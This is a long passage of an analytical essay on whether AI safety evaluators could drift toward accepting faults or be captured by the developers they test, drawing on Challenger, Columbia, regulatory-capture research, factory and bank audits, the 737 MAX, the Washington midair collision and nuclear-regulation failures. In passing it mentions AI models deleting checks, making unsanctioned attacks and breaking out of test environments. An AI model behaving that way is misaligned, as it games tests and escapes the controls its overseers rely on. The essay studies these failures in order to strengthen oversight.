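Feynman had likened flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. In that comparison chapter, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that someone who plays Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff thought each flight was safe. This is a good reply to the charge that the staff knowingly gambled with lives, but it doesn't weaken Feynman's main point that surviving one round is no evidence about the next, whatever the player believes.

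Columbia is a difficult case for supporters of a permanent evaluator. NASA was a permanent body with two decades of flight records and vivid memories of an earlier accident with similar causes. The records were incomplete, since nobody had noticed two of the seven foam losses until the board asked NASA to search its old pictures. But the original requirement and the reports of repeated damage were on file throughout. NASA's continuity made it possible to see the trend, but it also gave staff years of safe landings from which to conclude that foam was harmless.

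### What experiments add

Accident investigators study the accepted faults that led to disaster and rarely the ones that turned out to be harmless, so their reports can't show how often gradual acceptance is a mistake. Experiments can at least test whether gradual change affects people's judgment.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, had participants approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies, much as an auditor would. Some participants saw the estimates creep up to an inflated level over many rounds, while others saw them jump suddenly from a reasonable level to the same inflated one. Participants were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the increase had been gradual. Of the three experiments, this is the closest to an evaluator's work, because participants were judging someone else's conduct. The result calls for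 some caution because Harvard revoked first author Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded there was research misconduct in four of her other papers, which she denies.

Near-misses can mislead people in another way. For *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including NASA staff, to rate a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into trouble and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near-misses were more willing to take the risk.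 They seemed to feel safer, although the near-misses gave them no good reason to think the odds had improved.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) shows that standards can also tighten without anyone intending it. The researchers showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share gradually fell to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it. Participants did much the same when they judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people became less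 willing to call a dot blue.

An evaluator's standards could drift in either direction. If developers made cheating rare, testers might start to count trivial shortcuts as cheating, and their reports would understate the progress. If cheating became common, testers might stop counting borderline cases, and the reported rate would rise more slowly than the real one. To avoid both errors, an evaluator would need to re-score old and new transcripts together, without telling the scorers which were which.

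### How much of this applies to an AI evaluator?

AI evaluators have no history like the shuttle's, and the volunteers in these experiments had no expertise or reputation at stake in their answers. The comparison therefore depends on which conditions the cases share.

AI evaluators work under several of the conditions that can lead experts to accept what once alarmed them. Their staff repeatedly see the same kinds of fault, such as universal jailbreaks, and so far none has caused a catastrophe. Change usually comes one model at a time. Results can also be mixed, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. The most advanced models are experimental, as the shuttle was, so people expect faults, and a new one is not shocking in itself.

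AI evaluators often lack a baseline as clear as NASA's. The O-ring designers expected no erosion at all, so a newcomer could have compared any burned ring with that expectation. AI developers already expect a new model to misbehave sometimes, and an evaluator's standard can shift without leaving a trace if nobody has written it down. AISI, for example, had barely begun to set thresholds after its first year.

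The pressures on an evaluator are weaker, though. Thiokol's engineers were judging their own company's design, and NASA had launches to complete. An evaluator has no product that bad results could delay. Its deadlines are tight, but they mostly limit how much it can test and give the staff little reason to hope for a good result. An evaluator also doesn't repair the models, whereas repeated repairs were a large part of why NASA's engineers thought they had the problem under control.

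An evaluator like AISI also has no equivalent of NASA's flight readiness review, where officials signed a statement that known damage was acceptable, which set a precedent for the next flight. AISI's staff never have to persuade themselves that a release is safe. Without such a record, though, investigators might later struggle to find out when a fault had become acceptable. The commission could trace NASA's growing acceptance of damage, down to thousandths of an inch, because people had to write down their reasons for flying.

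Independence alone would not be enough. NASA had an outside safety panel, but Vaughan notes that it inspected infrequently, and safety staff heard about a problem only if the engineers had already decided it was serious. An AI evaluator that runs its own tests is in a much stronger position, because it can find faults that the developer considers trivial.

Normalization is most likely to affect familiar, ambiguous faults. NASA stopped flying when a fault clearly threatened the shuttle, and an AI evaluator would probably react just as strongly if a model did something new and obviously dangerous. It is more likely to relax its standard for something like the deleted checks in the invented example. Staff have seen those in every model, they have never done much harm, and they are only slightly more common than last time.

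## Does depending on the tested company soften an evaluator's findings?

NASA's engineers accepted burned seals largely because they believed the seals would hold. An evaluator could instead see a fault clearly and still describe it gently, because the company that built the model decides whether the evaluator gets to test the next one. Money and friendship can have the same effect. Scholars have studied these pressures since the 1950s, mostly as regulatory capture, and more recent research has measured some of them in factories, banks and nursing homes.

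### How scholars have explained capture

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein thought American regulatory commissions tended to go through a life cycle. It begins with a long public campaign that ends in a new law. The young agency is energetic, but its staff are inexperienced and the companies they face are well organized. Then the public and Congress lose interest, and the mature agency, short of allies, relies on precedent and good relations with the industry. In old age it mainly protects the companies from disturbance, until a scandal starts the cycle again. This is a problem for supporters of a permanent evaluator, because on Bernstein's account much of the decline comes simply with age. But he generalized from a handful of commissions, so his cycle is better read as a warning of what can happen than as a forecast.

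The economist George Stigler thought the problem usually started much earlier. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot to gain will organize and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Companies often want the state to protect them from new competitors, so this kind of capture can make an agency too strict. A large AI developer might welcome expensive testing requirements that its smaller rivals couldn't afford, or alarming reports about models that anyone can download for free.

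Other accounts focus on information. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model in 1991 in which an agency sometimes learns something about a company that the legislature does not know. The company would gain if the agency kept quiet, so it has a reason to reward silence. In the model, the agency's inside knowledge makes it both useful and worth capturing. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different tactic in 2010, in which companies give an agency more technical material than its staff can review. An AI developer could withhold its internal test results, or hand over a million transcripts just one week before release.

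James Kwak, another legal scholar, argued in a 2014 chapter on the financial crisis that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, by people of higher status, and by people they know socially. He called this cultural capture, and it requires neither bribes nor secrets. A bank supervisor who had adopted the industry's faith in financial innovation could approve risky products while sincerely trying to serve the public. AI evaluators are probably exposed to this too, since they belong to the same small technical field as the researchers whose models they test.

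Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), whose editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, complained that people use the word "capture" far too freely. A regulator's decision may please an industry because the decision is right, or because the regulator is short of staff or mistaken. Carpenter and Moss wanted anyone alleging capture to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

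Few accusations against an AI evaluator would meet that standard. Suppose an institute's reports become milder over five years. A critic would first have to say how harsh they should have been, which is difficult without a fixed threshold. The critic would then need evidence of what the developers did, such as a threat to withdraw access. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove because the companies may not have meant to influence anyone. The strict definition is useful for deciding whom to blame, but an evaluator's findings could soften for reasons it doesn't cover.

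### The trouble with NASA's safety overseers

Diane Vaughan's 1990 paper *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* examined the groups that were supposed to check NASA's work before the Challenger accident. NASA had its own safety and quality staff and an internal panel concerned with the shuttle's crew. Congress had also created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

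The outside panel was independent, but that left it with little direct knowledge of daily work on the shuttle. It relied on NASA for much of its information and could not force NASA to follow its advice. The internal staff were closer to the work but depended on NASA for their budgets, jobs and standing. At Marshall, which managed the booster rockets, the safety office answered to the managers whose work it checked. The presidential commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

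Vaughan argued that these weaknesses came from the relationship between the organizations, so more diligent individuals could not have removed them. Overseers need to be close enough to discover problems, but being closer makes it harder for them to punish anyone. Open conflict would also have harmed both sides, which encouraged them to negotiate.

An AI evaluator that runs its own tests still needs access to the developer's product, and the developer can refuse if access is voluntary, as it is for AISI.

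### A simple model of access

A small calculation shows how this dependence might affect what an evaluator publishes. All the figures are invented. The evaluator has a harsh finding, and publishing it would bring a benefit B. Future access to the developer's models is worth V, and there is a chance q that publication will end that access. The evaluator publishes if

B > q × V.

Suppose the benefit of publishing a finding (B) is 10 and the chance that publishing loses the evaluator its future access (q) is 0.2. If that access (V) is worth 40, the expected loss from publishing is 8, so the evaluator publishes. If it is worth 80, the expected loss is 16, so the evaluator withholds the finding. The decision switches when V passes 50, because the expected loss then exceeds the benefit.

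A long series of tests can push V past that point. Suppose the evaluator expects to test ten more of the developer's models. When the evaluator is new, it values each test at 4, so V is 40. Some years later, each test also extends a valuable record, and losing access would leave a permanent gap in it. The evaluator now values each test at 8, so V is 80, and the continuity meant to protect the baseline has given the developer more leverage. The evaluator withholds a finding it would have published when it was new, even though the fault is no less serious and the developer is no more likely to retaliate.

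The record may also raise B, the value of speaking out, because a finding that cheating has increased fivefold in four years is more useful to the public than a single rate with nothing to compare it to. If B also doubled, to 20, the evaluator would again choose to publish. Continuity makes the evaluator less willing to publish only if it raises the value of access proportionally more than the value of speaking out.

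Evaluators can also choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Let h be the harshness of the report, from 0 for a bland one to 1 for the full finding. Suppose the benefit is 10h and the chance of losing access is 0.2h², so that mild criticism carries hardly any risk. The evaluator then does best by choosing the h that maximizes

10h − 0.2h²V,

which is 25/V, or 1 if V is below 25. When V is 40, the best choice is about 0.63, and when V is 80, it is about 0.31. This evaluator never suppresses a finding outright. Its reports just get blander as its record gets longer, and no single report would look like a cover-up.

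An evaluator can soften its reports even if the developer never threatens it, because it acts on its own estimate of q. If it always softens them, it never learns whether the developer would have tolerated a harsh one. Its estimate could also be much too high, since cutting off a well-known public institute just after a critical report would look terrible, and developers benefit from outside testers who find flaws they missed. AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks and later tested the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that a harsh finding need not end the relationship, though one case can't establish how developers usually react.

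The evaluator in this model may also be acting in good faith. The public benefits if someone tests the next ten AI models, so staff could withhold a finding to protect future access and be willing to defend that choice. But the same reasoning will apply next time. If the evaluator expects to withhold each future finding too, much of the value it places on future access is illusory. Access keeps some value because the evaluator can still warn the developer and ministers in private. But staff who say they are saving their credibility for a more serious case should be able to say roughly what that case would look like.

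Rewarding evaluators for harsh findings would raise B, but it could also discourage them from investing in good detection. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows this in a game-theory model of private AI regulators. In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and companies see its decision before choosing how safe to be. If the government pays only when the regulator catches unsafe behavior, a good regulator deters that behavior and so earns nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing. The government gets better results if it always pays them except when they miss unsafe behavior they should have detected. This scheme needs someone who can discover what the regulator missed, and for the most advanced AI models there may be nobody better placed to do that than the evaluator itself.

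### When the company chooses its auditor

The best evidence that dependence changes findings comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by an auditor they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that involved 473 plants.

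The ordinary system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, and some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half the plants in a reformed system. There, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more. Near the end of that year, the engineers made the same unannounced checks at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, so that the researchers could compare what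 auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys. These were the results for particulates, a form of air pollution:

| Share of readings | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system: above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Ordinary system: just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system: just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who invented readings seem to have chosen ones that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

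Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system, so auditors' findings depended on the terms of the job, and the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The reforms changed nearly everything in the access model. A plant could no longer dismiss its auditor for a bad report, which brought q close to zero, and the repeat checks and bonuses raised the benefit of telling the truth. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but other evidence from the second year suggests that the bonuses helped.

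The Gujarat auditors were private firms competing for customers, and plants could buy a favorable report. A government evaluator has a public budget and much less to gain from pleasing a developer, so we can infer little about AISI from the size of the effect in Gujarat. Commercial AI testers are more like the Gujarat auditors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them.

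Who paid the auditor mattered much less in a study of factories that supply international brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. Brands nearly always decided which factories the auditors would visit, so a factory usually couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor as plants in Gujarat could. That may be why the effect was smaller, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

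### Two examiners for the same bank

Government inspectors can also apply the same rules very differently. Many American banks hold state charters, and since the 1990s state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The schedule was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

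Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, and state examiners made the rest. State examiners made slightly more of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which probably leave the most room for judgment. An AI evaluator would have at least as much room for judgment when assessing how serious a violation is.

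The leniency seems to have had consequences. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into severe difficulty later. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in the gap between the two ratings was associated with about a 40% increase in that likelihood. This correlation doesn't prove that every lenient rating was a mistake, since some bank failures are a normal result of lending. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the difference between federal and state examiners to study the effects of strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis.

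Agarwal and colleagues found little evidence that capture explains the states' leniency. The states whose examiners most often moved into finance were stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job. Measures of corruption in state government didn't predict leniency either. The local economy mattered most. A one standard deviation rise in state unemployment widened the gap between state and federal ratings by about 50%, apparently because state officials did not want to hurt local banks and borrowers in bad times. States that spent less of their budget on training examiners were also more lenient.

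These tests are better at detecting corruption and job-seeking than the cultural capture Kwak had in mind. State examiners were especially lenient toward large banks, which pay higher fees to state regulators and can more easily leave for another regulator. The access model would predict this leniency, but it could also arise because large banks matter more to the local economy and are harder to understand. The data could not separate these explanations.

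The banking evidence suggests that an evaluator's findings can soften without any pressure from the companies it tests. A government that hopes AI will bring investment and jobs may not want its institute to embarrass a leading developer, and the institute's staff will know that. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless the developer had worked to bring it about, but readers of the institute's reports would get the same mild account either way.

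### Inspectors who keep coming back

In their factory study, Short and colleagues separated auditors' experience of the job from their familiarity with a particular site, two things that usually go together. They found that auditors with more years at the auditing company reported more violations, although each extra year added less. But teams that included someone who had already audited the factory reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5.

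Later audits of a factory found fewer problems, possibly because factories improve between visits. The researchers therefore compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the number of earlier audits. The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it was sending familiar auditors to factories that were improving anyway. The researchers could not tell from the data why returning auditors found fewer problems. The auditors may have rechecked the problems they already knew about and missed new ones, or become friendly with the factory managers. In interviews, several managers at auditing companies said that sending the same people back could save time and money.

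A difference of 0.3 violations per audit is small, and it rests on the auditors' own counts, which nobody independently checked. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied American medical device factories and used recalls as a better outcome measure, since defective devices eventually lead to them. The inspectors worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency with a legal right to enter the factories, so they did not need to please a company to get paid or gain access.

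INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), an announcement from the journal's publisher, describes a study of 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. An inspector's findings on a first visit to a factory predicted well whether its products would later be recalled. Findings from return visits were much less informative, as George Ball explained in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose when the same inspector returned, whatever that inspector concluded. Ball saw this as a sign of complacency. The researchers estimated that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total.

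The trade publication Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reported that recall risk rose by 57% after an inspector's third audit of a company. This figure is less reliable than the finding about first and second visits because it rests on far less data. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. Factories that see the same inspector three or more times may also be unusual in other ways. For example, the FDA might send an inspector back to a plant with a persistent problem, which would raise both the number of visits and the number of recalls.

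The banking research is consistent with the factory study on experience, since states with a larger share of examiners who had served more than five years were less lenient. Staff at a permanent AI evaluator should likewise get better at spotting trouble as they test more kinds of model, but they may start to miss it after years of testing one developer's models and talking to the same people there. A small institute with only a few major developers to test will find it hard to give staff that experience without also making them familiar with particular developers.

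### When a close relationship helps

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found much less to worry about among Australian nursing home inspectors. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) separates three attitudes that people often lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and being reluctant to get tough. These attitudes were only weakly related, so an inspector could sympathize with struggling managers and still enforce the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture was a fairly weak effect that varied with the situation, rather than being a fixed trait of particular inspectors.

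This is a good reason not to treat every friendly evaluator as a captured one. But it doesn't rule out the effects found in factories and banks, which were often modest averages across thousands of visits. A 4% drop in reported violations would be hard to notice in any one inspector's attitudes. Nursing home inspectors also had legal authority to walk in and look for themselves, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the company controls access.

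Friendliness can also produce better results. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), a later study of the same nursing homes, Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors had trusted them. People may be more willing to admit a problem if they expect fair treatment, since expecting punishment gives them a reason to hide it. An inspector who has to find every problem alone will probably find fewer.

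AI testing depends heavily on developers' help, since AISI asks them for much more than the public version of a model. A developer that expected a hostile report could provide the bare minimum and still claim to have cooperated. AISI would still be free to write what it wanted, but it would barely have been able to test the model.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes this as a difficult balance. Close relationships with companies had given the British and American institutes access to unreleased models, but critics feared that these relationships would weaken oversight, particularly where access rested on voluntary promises from the companies. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute can work with developers more easily if it leaves regulation to other agencies. That is plausible, since a company has less to fear from a tester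 that can't fine it. But such a tester usually can't compel the company to provide its next model either, so the arrangement may leave q higher than it would be for a regulator.

Cooperation also makes softened findings harder to recognize. Suppose an evaluator tells a developer privately that its model breaks out of test environments, the developer fixes the fault before release, and the public report mentions only "areas for improvement". The public is safer than if the developer had refused to share the model. But the next time the fault appears, perhaps in a worse form, nobody outside the two organizations will know it has happened before. An outsider would have to compare what the evaluator told the developer with what it told the public to find out whether it had softened its account.

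## What happened to regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and banks?

Official inquiries can make that comparison, because they can demand private letters, internal emails and risk estimates, and can question the people who wrote them. But most inquiries begin only after something has gone badly wrong. Investigators asked what the regulator had known beforehand, and why it had not done more, after two sets of air accidents, a near miss at an American nuclear plant, the Fukushima disaster and the collapse of a bank.

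### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, had certified the design in 2017.

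Before the first crash, the FAA knew little about MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. It reports that Boeing staff planned in 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing gave the software more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response time of four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing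 had told the FAA about the test.

After the first crash, the FAA knew much more. In December 2018, its staff estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, even with the emergency instructions the FAA had sent to pilots. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying in the meantime.

The committee called this gambling with the public's safety, though the decision looks less reckless over the period that officials had in mind. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years, if spread evenly, is one crash for every 9,600 years that a plane is in service. If about 400 planes were in service on average until July, the chance of another crash before the fix was 2 or 3%.

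However, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. Investigators later established that the fault had already occurred on two flights. One crashed, and the crew of the other recovered with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, the expected number of crashes would have been 50 times higher, and a second crash before July would have been more likely than not, and one did happen in March.

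The FAA relaxed its practice of examining new and critical systems itself. The law lets the agency delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, and officials intended this for well-understood, low-risk designs. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, leaving the FAA with 12, down from 59. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as critical to safety, although it could act on the reading of a single sensor.

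The House Transportation Committee attributed this partly to commercial pressure, since Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and partly to complacency after years of safe flying. Senior FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own engineers over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In an internal survey, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Boeing surveyed its employees who did the FAA's work in 2016, and 39% of those who answered said they had felt "undue pressure".

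The House committee concluded that the FAA's weak oversight resulted from regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other investigators raised some of the same concerns. The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The FAA ran those tests after both crashes, while it was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

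DOT OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA still misunderstood MCAS, partly because its guidance didn't adequately cover new technology in an old aircraft design.

Boeing's secrecy explains much of what went wrong before October 2018, because an agency can't get used to a fault it doesn't know about. It excuses much less of what the FAA did afterward. By December 2018, the agency had made its own estimate of the danger. Ali Bahrami, its top safety official, later told committee staff that what the agency learned about MCAS after the first crash had not raised serious red flags for him. He explained that the design relied on pilots to step in.

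### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so in this case it did not depend on a company to tell it what was happening.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates air accidents in the United States. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the board's analysis to Congress through its chairwoman. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) system recorded helicopters and airplanes near Reagan National Airport (DCA) passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 15,000 times, an average of 390 times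 a month. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in less than five years. Control tower staff had identified a danger spot where a helicopter and an airplane later collided, and had proposed changes to the helicopter chart. The FAA's air traffic organization resisted, and little changed.

Controllers normally had to keep a helicopter and an airliner 1.5 miles apart, or 500 feet apart vertically. Under an exception called visual separation, no minimum distance applied if one crew saw the other aircraft and took responsibility for avoiding it. Around Washington, the exception had become the usual practice in good weather, and people had begun to use it even before the required sighting. A crew must see the other aircraft before asking for visual separation, but an Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen it, if he knew it was far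 away. The investigators thought the instructor on the helicopter that crashed had probably picked up the same habit. Two months before the accident, a team checking the tower's work heard a controller tell airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had reported seeing them.

A helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner approaching the runway the jet was using. FAA rules required a review of such routes every year, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for this chart.

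Much of the pressure came from the volume of traffic. Airlines bunched their flights together, and controllers used visual separation to keep traffic moving. The tower's operations manager said a "make it work" attitude had become normal. In 2023, staff at the regional control center asked for a lower arrival rate, but their request never reached senior officials because it was "too political". Controllers also heard the collision alarm so often that it had become somewhat less effective. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of these alarms are nuisance alarms. In the half hour before the accident, the alarm was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions.

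The FAA's software produced 874 reports on risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them individually, mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as a near midair collision. But an encounter could be dangerous without breaking a rule, because visual separation let pilots choose their own distance. The NTSB also found that the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close. AI evaluators have similar difficulty judging how serious a violation is.

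Counting close encounters could have given a better idea of the danger. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 show 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters on the two main routes, but only 348 within 500 feet. Halving the distance cut the number by a factor of about 12. If that pattern continued, there would have been about 29 encounters within 250 feet, two or three within 125 feet, and 0.2 within about 60 feet, which is roughly the distance at which aircraft of this size would touch. This crude estimate puts the chance of a collision over those seven years at roughly one in five. The real chance may have been lower, because pilots who see each other take avoiding action. But before the accident, the FAA had not used these data to track close encounters.

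The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but failed to analyze it sufficiently or act in time. The board also criticized the Army for having no program to monitor flight data from helicopters operating near major airports. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the board's statement of probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach. In its analysis, the board cited Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance and found "a drift in operating practices" among controllers and helicopter crews.

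### A corroded reactor in Ohio

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The lining held and nobody was hurt.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors already knew of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion at the plant. They did not recognize how important these signs were or fully pass on what they knew. Leaks of this kind were common at similar reactors, which probably made them easier to overlook.

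The NRC also had a more specific warning in 2001, when inspectors at other plants found cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor lid. If a crack ran all the way around a tube, the tube could break loose and let cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it shut the plant down for refueling at the end of March 2002.

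NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but the agency never issued it and instead agreed with the company on a date in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general examined the decision in a December 2002 report. The agency was supposed to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, but the inspector general found that it had informally begun to require something close to absolute proof of a problem before shutting one down. That change matters a great deal when the evidence is uncertain, because the same facts can be too weak to prove that a plant is dangerous and too weak to show that it is safe.

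The inspector general concluded that the NRC made its decision in large part because it wanted to limit the cost to FirstEnergy. The agency was apparently easily persuaded that an early shutdown would be a heavy burden on the company.

GAO described the corrosion as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced picture of its actions. The NRC had a point insofar as critics blamed the delay for the hole, because the acid had been eating into the lid for years and an inspection in December would have found nearly as much damage as the one in February and March. The delay is better evidence of how the NRC handled a known risk than of what caused the corrosion. The more serious mistake came earlier, when inspectors saw signs of leaks and did not follow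 them up.

### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former government science adviser. The commission reported in July 2012.

The commission found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

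NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, first failed to enforce the deadline for bringing old plants up to new standards. After Japan issued stricter earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to check their reactors against them. TEPCO was supposed to finish in 2009 but postponed the work to 2016, and NISA did not hold it to the original date. NISA knew that the plant needed strengthening to meet the guidelines, yet it let TEPCO decide when to act. This is a clear example of drift in response, because NISA kept the new standard but stopped expecting anyone to meet it on time.

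The commission also described an earlier lapse, in which regulators told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all power because it was so unlikely. The regulators then asked the operators to help write the justification. An agency that does this is very unlikely to discover that its conclusion is wrong.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. It also relied on the industry for much of its expertise. Nuclear companies worried that stricter rules would interrupt the operation of existing reactors and weaken their position in lawsuits. Regulators also had a reason not to demand major changes, because doing so would have suggested that the plants they had already approved were unsafe.

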